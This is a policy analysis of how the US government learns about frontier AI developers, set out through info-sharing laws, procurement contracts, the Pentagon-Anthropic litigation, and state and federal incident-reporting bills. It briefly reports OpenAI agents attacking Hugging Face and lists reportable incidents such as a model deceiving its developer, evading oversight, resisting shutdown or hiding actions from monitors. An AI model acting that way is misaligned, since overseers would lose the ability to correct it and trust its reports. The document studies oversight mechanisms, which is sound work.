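The government followed the statement with more voluntary measures. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches and other incidents. A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices. The Force's 120 days end on February 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, the Force does not appear to have published its recommendations or Michael's process.

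The gap also affects diplomacy. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but Washington can't pass on an incident that no company has reported to it.

### Laws that protect companies that share

A developer that wants to share may still worry that its report will end up in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces this risk for information about cyberattacks. A company can share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical traces of an attack or the flaw it exploited, with the government and other companies, but must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. If it follows the act's procedures, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing, antitrust law doesn't prevent it from sharing with competitors, and the public can't obtain the information through a records request. Regulators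 also generally can't use the information to punish the company's lawful activities.

The act is close to what supporters of cooperation want, but it covers only part of what developers know. OpenAI could use it to share the methods its agents used against Hugging Face, but a test showing that a model can help design a pathogen is not a cyber threat indicator, and neither is a plan for a large training run. Indicators sent through the Department of Homeland Security also go to other agencies, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which may deter companies that are wary of intelligence agencies.

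The act is also close to expiring. A September stopgap moved its end date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a provision in the House's annual defense bill that would extend the act through 2035. The provision would also add a definition of AI to the act. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on its own defense bill, by a vote of 50 to 46. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). If the act lapses, companies can still share information, but the act won't protect what they share afterward.

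Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could support broader cooperation. Frontier developers compete, so an agreement to delay dangerous models or use the same safeguards could lead to an antitrust suit. Section 708 lets the President or his delegate bring competitors together to write a "voluntary agreement" if he finds a possible direct threat to the national defense. The Attorney General must consult the chairman of the FTC and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

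A company that follows an approved agreement can use its compliance as a defense in an antitrust case. A rival or customer can still sue, and the company has to prove that it followed the agreement's terms. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment, and Trump ordered similar agreements for nuclear fuel in 2025. Unlike section 705, section 708 has no expiry date.

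The government doesn't appear to have made such an agreement with frontier developers. It could propose one under which they would share incident reports, compare dangerous test results and agree on when to warn one another. Joining would be voluntary, but officials would learn a good deal from the developers that joined, because a federal official must chair the meetings at which companies draw up the agreement.

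## The case for contract leverage

Federal agencies also buy AI, and they can write contracts that require developers to provide information. If a developer doesn't provide it, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or sue. CAISI has no such remedies under its testing agreements. A contracting officer can also ask about safety without suspecting a violation or relying on an export or consumer protection law. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal to use this leverage on the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican sponsor, said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs" to stop insider threats, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA).

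### What a contract can reveal

Most of the information an agency gets through a purchase is about the product. The agency can ask for a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities, limits and test results, and it can test the model before using it. The Defense Department did this with Anthropic's model, Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and outside cloud providers tested each new version with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests, so they gave the department independent evidence about the model it was buying, but not about Anthropic's next model.

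When an agency buys a commercial product, federal auditors can typically examine only records directly pertinent to transactions under the contract. They could check whether a developer had billed the agency correctly, but not read the logs of an unreleased model. An agency can negotiate for broader audit rights, but the developer will probably want something in return.

Incident clauses let the government see more of the company. A standard Defense Department clause requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected systems for 90 days, and let the department examine them. But the clause mainly covers systems that hold defense information, so a developer might not have to report the theft of an unreleased model's weights from a research cluster that held none.

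Developers that want sensitive government work must also accept security vetting. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, examines how a service protects government data. A facility clearance, which allows a company to handle classified information, is more demanding and requires the company to disclose its ownership and foreign ties, report changes in them and accept security reviews. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received a Top Secret clearance. Officials would have learned a good deal about who controls the company and how it protects secrets, but not necessarily about what its research models can do.

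Many developers sell to the government through other companies. Anthropic did so when the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, in March 2025. A flow-down clause requires the main contractor to include its own contractual duties in its subcontracts, so that they also bind the developer. Without one, the government can only question a reseller that may know little about how the developer trained the model.

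| Contract term | What the government learns | Developer or product? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card and usage policy | The model's stated abilities, limits and permitted uses | Product |
| Tests before deployment | How the delivered model behaves | Product |
| Ordinary audit clause | Billing and other records of the purchase | Mostly product |
| FedRAMP approval | How the cloud service protects government data | Mostly product |
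| Defense cyber incident clause | Breaches of systems that hold defense information | Part of the developer |
| Facility clearance | Ownership, foreign ties, and security around classified work | Developer |

### The rules on federal purchases

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued one memorandum on using AI and another on buying it. Under the first, M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI, such as AI that helps decide who receives benefits, before using it. An agency that can't see the code, model or training data may test the system by asking it questions and observing the answers. In the second, M-25-22, OMB tells agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor and to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

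OMB issued M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". An agency that buys a language model must now obtain the model's usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The order tells OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights or other sensitive technical data. The rules therefore give agencies better documentation but little information about the developer's security or unreleased work.

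In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, published a draft of a stricter clause for its contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden sellers' own license terms. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists six main duties in the draft, including disclosing the AI systems that a contractor uses in its work. This disclosure would have shown agencies which models they were relying on, and therefore which contracts to check if a model turned out to be dangerous.

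GSA postponed the draft and extended the comment period, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). Its June revision focused on government data in large language models. The revision dropped a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer could plausibly describe its training methods and some of its internal test results as trade secrets. The clause was still a proposal when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it on July 20.

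The Defense Department's largest known deals with frontier developers began in 2025, when it announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In May 2026, it announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", which is exempt from most procurement rules. Such deals don't automatically include the department's usual audit and incident clauses, so its negotiators have to ask for them. The 2025 announcements describe how the military wanted to use AI but don't mention what the developers had to disclose.

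The bill from Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would settle some of this by statute. It covers companies with defense AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report:

- how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights
- known or suspected incidents such as espionage, theft or sabotage of their models
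- anything that presents an acute national security risk, within 72 hours

Companies would submit the security information with their bids and recertify it at least every 90 days. The Pentagon would therefore learn about the developer as well as the product. But apart from the 72-hour notices, the bill focuses on security, so a developer wouldn't routinely have to report what its most capable model could do. The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee.

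### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known use of contract leverage concerned Anthropic's usage policy, not reporting. Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control. The Pentagon could test Claude thoroughly, but Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it had to trust the Pentagon's promise to comply.

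In fall 2025, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar language into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

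Dario Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department then made formal designations under two statutes:

- Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress enacted after finding in 2010 that military systems were vulnerable, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.
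- Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company didn't meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban its unrelated business with defense contractors. She left the department free to choose another vendor.

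The D.C. Circuit took a different view of section 4713. On April 8, it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling, because the statute before it didn't require a bad motive.

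Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from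 using it in defense work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

### Control and information

Supporters of contract leverage can fairly say that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about control over military uses, not government visibility. Anthropic had accepted the security vetting and the department's tests, and it didn't refuse to share test results or report breaches. A demand for faster incident reports would probably not have ended in court. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also defends the Pentagon's demand itself, arguing that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

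Still, the case suggests that contract leverage can make developers less candid when officials use it for control. In his emails to the department, Amodei explained where Claude was unreliable and how it could fail. The D.C. Circuit later cited, in support of the designation, Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Other developers' lawyers might now advise them to say less about a model's built-in limits, which are among the facts a careful buyer most needs to know.

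The department also made poor use of information it could already get. Emil Michael, its research chief, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut, showed that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The department later shifted its argument to the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. The department's own technical staff could presumably have corrected the first claim before Hegseth acted on it.

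Contract leverage also had little to do with one of the year's most important disclosures. Anthropic was fighting the government in court when it briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos, before making the model available outside the company. It announced the model on April 7, about a month after the designation. According to news reports cited in the California order, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it.

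### How much the contracts are worth

Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI's had the same ceiling but was to last about a year.

| Developer | Maximum contract value a year | Annualized revenue | Contract as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $100 million | Over $5 billion (August 2025) | Under 2% |
| Anthropic | $100 million | Over $65 billion (July 2026) | Under 0.2% |
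| OpenAI | About $200 million | Over $20 billion (2025) | Under 1% |

The companies gave the two 2025 revenue figures, and Reuters reported the 2026 figure, citing a single source. The contract values are ceilings, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million when it signed with OpenAI. Some civilian deals are worth even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their models to agencies for $1 in August 2025.

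The government has much more leverage through its contractors than through these direct payments. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the maximum its agreement could have paid in a year. But much of that pressure came from the ban on unrelated business, which Judge Lin held unlawful. The government would be on safer legal ground if it required contractors to use, for defense work, only models whose developers file security reports.

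### Companies and models outside the contract

Supporters say that if one developer declines to sell, others will take its place. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and the eight agreements in May support that claim. Competition helps the government buy a good model on acceptable terms, but it doesn't help it learn about every dangerous one. If the developer with the most worrying model refuses the terms, reports from its competitors won't show what that model can do.

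Unreleased models create a similar gap even when a developer does sell to the government. In the earlier power-grid example, a contract for the San Francisco company's older chatbot would normally give the agency tests and documents for that chatbot alone. The agency could ask for a clause covering all the company's models, as the Senate bill appears to do for security incidents. But such a clause resembles regulation more the further it extends beyond what the agency is buying.

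### Conditions that go beyond the purchase

The government doesn't have to buy from any particular company, but the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions generally bars it from using a purchase to make a company give up a constitutional right. In a 2013 case about grants to fight AIDS abroad, the Supreme Court distinguished conditions that define what a program pays for from conditions that control a recipient's speech outside the program. An agency can therefore require a vendor to report breaches of the service the agency is buying, but a requirement that the vendor stop criticizing federal AI policy would be much harder to defend.

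Inspections follow a similar pattern. In 1946, the Supreme Court held that a Navy contractor who had agreed to let officials inspect his records couldn't later object on privacy grounds. (It vacated the judgment the next year for other reasons.) But the Court was discussing business documents related to his contracts, so the case gives less support to a clause that would open a developer's entire research program to inspection.

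The President also needs statutory authority to impose conditions on all contractors. Presidents usually rely on a 1949 law about economy and efficiency in procurement. Several appeals courts blocked President Biden from using it to require vaccinations for contractors' employees, partly because the requirement looked more like public health policy than purchasing. A duty to report stolen weights has a closer connection to procurement, because thieves could study the weights for weaknesses in a model that agencies use. A duty to report every planned training run would be harder to justify on those grounds.

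Courts defer more to the government when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates. In the Anthropic litigation, Judge Lin found that the measures against the company went far beyond a buyer's decisions. According to Lawfare's notes from the hearing, the Justice Department's own lawyer said that an across-the-board ban on dealing with the company would be "getting more into regulatory framework".

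### Grants, computing resources and land

Supporters also point out that the government can offer more than purchases. Title III of the Defense Production Act allows subsidies, loans and purchase commitments for industries essential to defense, and those deals could carry reporting conditions too. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that this influence is limited by how much money is in the act's fund. One award during the COVID-19 pandemic provided $133 million for masks, too little to change a frontier developer's plans much.

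The government would have stronger leverage if it controlled enough computing resources. Federal supercomputers are valuable to universities and small companies, but the leading developers have access to larger clusters of AI chips. Title I of the act could in theory let the President allocate scarce chips to developers that accept Commerce's conditions. The institute calls this unprecedentedly aggressive, and no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War ended.

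Leasing federal land is probably the most practical of these options, because developers need large sites with plenty of electricity. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers. The order would have required developers to follow security standards for model weights and cooperate with government evaluations of models on the sites. Trump revoked it that July, but his administration kept offering land, and the Energy Department selected four sites.

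A new lease could require the developer to report its cluster sizes, its large training runs and any theft of weights from the site. These duties would clearly relate to the benefit the lease provides and could last for decades, much longer than a typical software contract. They would cover only what happened on that site, so a developer could still train its most sensitive model on private land.

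## The case for reporting statutes

Unlike a lease or contract, which binds only a company that signs it, a reporting statute would cover a developer wherever it trained its models, even if it wanted nothing from the government. Supporters say only legislation can create a specific, enforceable duty that can outlast a president. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican with his own reporting bill, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

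Lawmakers from both parties have proposed reporting statutes, and some companies want them too. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, 2026, according to Reuters, less than two months after its agents' attack on Hugging Face became public. A single national law could also spare OpenAI from having to follow a growing number of state laws, so its support is stronger evidence that it would accept federal rules than that it wants strict ones.

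### What a statute adds

A statute can impose a standing duty on developers to report, with a named trigger and a deadline. The FTC and congressional committees have not imposed such a duty. A statute can also cover dangers unrelated to consumers, investors or exports, such as the one posed by the unreleased model in the power-grid example.

Statutes can also impose penalties, which the Super Intelligence Force's "not optional" statement did not include. The main House bills would allow fines of $1 million or $2 million a day.

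One argument for a reporting statute is that it would last longer than an executive order. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. A president can't cancel a statutory duty alone, but he could weaken it, because he appoints the officials who write the detailed rules and decide whether to sue. They could delay the rules or announce that they won't enforce them, as Commerce did with the export rule on model weights.

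The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies that run essential services to report serious cyber incidents, but it left CISA to define which incidents count. Four years later the definition was still unsettled, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of a proposed federal AI framework. The institute expects the phrase "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble.

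Congress can reduce these risks by defining the reportable events in the statute and letting someone outside the administration enforce it. A law that left both to a federal agency would depend on the president almost as much as an executive order does.

### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer counts as "large" and has additional duties if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

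After discovering a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
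- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning roughly that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The requirement of death or injury makes the law much narrower than it first appears. If thieves copied a developer's weights and nobody had yet been killed or injured, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft. But a warning would be most useful then, because other developers could check whether the same thieves had targeted them too.

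The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use go to the same office. A large developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the office in writing, without its consent. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has made, so a company that looks less closely at its internal models has less to summarize.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, makes false statements or breaks its own published safety framework. Anthropic would earn $1 million in about eight minutes at the $65 billion in annualized revenue that Reuters reported for it in July 2026. The fine probably matters less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit and the reluctance of company lawyers to approve a clear violation of the law.

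Federal agencies have no right to see what California receives. State officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized annual summary of incidents until 2027, so as of early December 2026 outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported, or whether the reports contained anything the companies hadn't already announced.

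SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit of what developers claim. California passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's in many respects but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Since 2017, the department has required those companies to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it has experience with urgent and incomplete reports. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

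Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill's main addition is an annual independent audit. When a developer writes its own reports, the state learns only what the developer noticed and chose to emphasize. An auditor can compare the developer's promises with its records. An annual audit is too slow to give warning of an incident, but it might reveal that a developer had failed to report one.

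### The FRONTIER Act

The broadest federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It has three tiers, each of which adds duties to the one before:

- Any developer that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model when it releases it.
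- A large developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and summarize the risks of internal use every three months.
- A very large developer has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the same period. It must also give a licensed outside assessor continuing access to its records, staff and systems.

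A developer has to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to reach a higher tier. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore spend $10 billion on training without becoming a large developer. It would still have to report incidents, but it wouldn't have to file the summaries of internal use. This is a serious omission, because such a laboratory might use its models only internally.

The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's, but it doesn't require that stolen weights or loss of control result in death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers require no harm at all. It adds that the bill allows 72 hours for reporting, down from 15 days in an earlier draft from the same sponsors. The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't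 wait until its own investigation ends.

Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to any state attorney general who chose to receive them. A developer that violated the reporting rules would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the participating attorneys general could sue for it if the federal government didn't. This is a good answer to the worry that a president might ignore the law, at least once the reporting system exists.

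The registry would show Commerce who owns the large developers. A private company would have to name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, including those who had held one in the past five years. Officials could use this to look for foreign investors with unusual influence.

The licensed assessors would probably add the most to the government's knowledge, because they wouldn't depend on a developer's summary of its own work. They would examine unredacted records and cover internal use as well as released models. They would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't revise it first. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

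Because each developer would hire its own assessor, an assessor might be lenient with a valuable client. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and annual federal reviews of the assessors' independence. An assessor can also lose its license if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy.

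The bill has some weaknesses that Congress could fix easily:

- The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.
- The reporting rules don't require notice of a planned training run, which was the main feature of BIS's 2024 proposal. Commerce would know who the large developers were, but not necessarily what they were about to train.
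- One clause has developers send the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the annual audit, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication they redact. The first clause would give a reluctant company something to argue about.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. This procedure would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds. Developers might be more willing to report bad news if they knew which procedure would follow. They couldn't have known that before Commerce's June directive against Anthropic. But the possibility of suspension would still give them a strong reason to describe a problem as mildly as possible.

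### Other federal proposals

Moran's bill covers more kinds of information. Under the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would then have seven days to report any of the following:

- a model's attempt to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or resist shutdown
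- theft of weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research, if this could seriously affect national security or public safety
- a near miss that the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent

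The third item extends the reporting duty beyond incidents. The company in the power-grid example would have to report what its model could do even though the model had caused no incident, provided that Commerce had designated it. However, the duty depends on what the developer "knows, or reasonably believes", so a company that never ran the relevant test might have nothing to report, as under the 2023 order.

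Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and six committee chairs about a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to pass on supplemental reports. The text seems to set no deadline for other first reports, which may be a drafting error.

Moran would limit what officials can do with the reports in return for developers' candor. Officials couldn't use a report as evidence against the developer, to regulate the developer, or to take enforcement action, except over the reporting duty itself. They could still act to prevent harm, and prosecutors could use evidence they had obtained independently. The bargain resembles the one that protects pilots who report their mistakes to NASA, but developers would have to report, and a violation could cost up to $2 million a day.

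Moran's bill expressly allows Commerce to share reports with intelligence agencies, which would have to observe the same limits. It doesn't restrict how long those agencies could keep the reports or stop them from searching the reports for employees' names. Obernolte and Trahan would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, without addressing intelligence agencies separately.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, with Moran on July 23. The bill is mainly about shutting models down, but it also requires operators to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include a model interfering with a shutdown order, concealing its actions from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing don't have to be reported.

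The bill applies to a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at current American cloud prices, but only if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These tests exclude a model that a developer uses only internally, and probably a new model in its first months on the market.

The cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips took 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, or about 69 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million and meets the test, but at $1 an hour it costs about $69 million and doesn't. The bill requires Homeland Security to update its definitions annually, so officials could correct this if they noticed it.

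Senators Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) prefer direct government testing. Their 2023 framework called for an independent body that would license developers, audit them and require reports of adverse incidents. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing program at the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. They couldn't release a model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Officials could check a developer's claims by testing the model themselves, but they would also have to protect some of the industry's most valuable files.

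Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat likely to chair the Commerce Committee, has published a framework with six principles. According to the National Law Review, these include enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that developers would promptly report loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber abilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. The reporting requirement will need a specific deadline in place of "promptly" before anyone can enforce it.

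The table compares the California and New York laws with the federal bills.

| Law or bill | Covered developers | What they report | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an authority if lives are at imminent risk; summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
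| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations; more duties in two higher tiers | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use; ownership | Commerce Department, and states that opt in | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk; summaries every three months | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
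| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Incidents, near misses and dangerous abilities | Commerce Department | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Up to $2 million a day |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in annual revenue from the system | Loss of control, concealment, and deadly or costly failures | Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
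| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations | Models and related materials for testing | Energy Department | On request | At least $1 million a day |

If all of these were in force and a developer discovered on March 1, 2027, that thieves had copied its weights without hurting anyone, it would have to tell Commerce by March 4 under the FRONTIER Act and by March 8 under Moran's bill, but it would not have to tell California.

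### Whether a federal law should displace the states

Disagreement over preempting state AI laws has held up federal legislation more than disagreement over what developers should report. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). But the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

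Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order directed a Justice Department task force to contest state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The order can cost a state money for keeping its law, but a developer that stopped reporting to California because of the order would still be breaking California law.

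In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, included incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Washington Examiner reported that the draft wouldn't override laws such as Illinois's, but Trahan's office wrote that it would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead.

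Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) opposed the draft as written but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers an "excellent first step".

The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports, but dropped the three-year limit. States couldn't "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposed "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. It is unclear whether "new" would spare obligations that already existed when the bill became law. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, so the sponsors apparently meant to displace them.

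Under the original clause, developers might also have gone up to six months without having to send incident reports to anyone. The clause has no delayed start, while Commerce would have up to 180 days to set up its system for receiving the reports, and developers would have at least a year before their first audits. If the bill became law on February 1, 2027, states might have to stop enforcing their reporting rules that day, but the federal system might not open until July 31.

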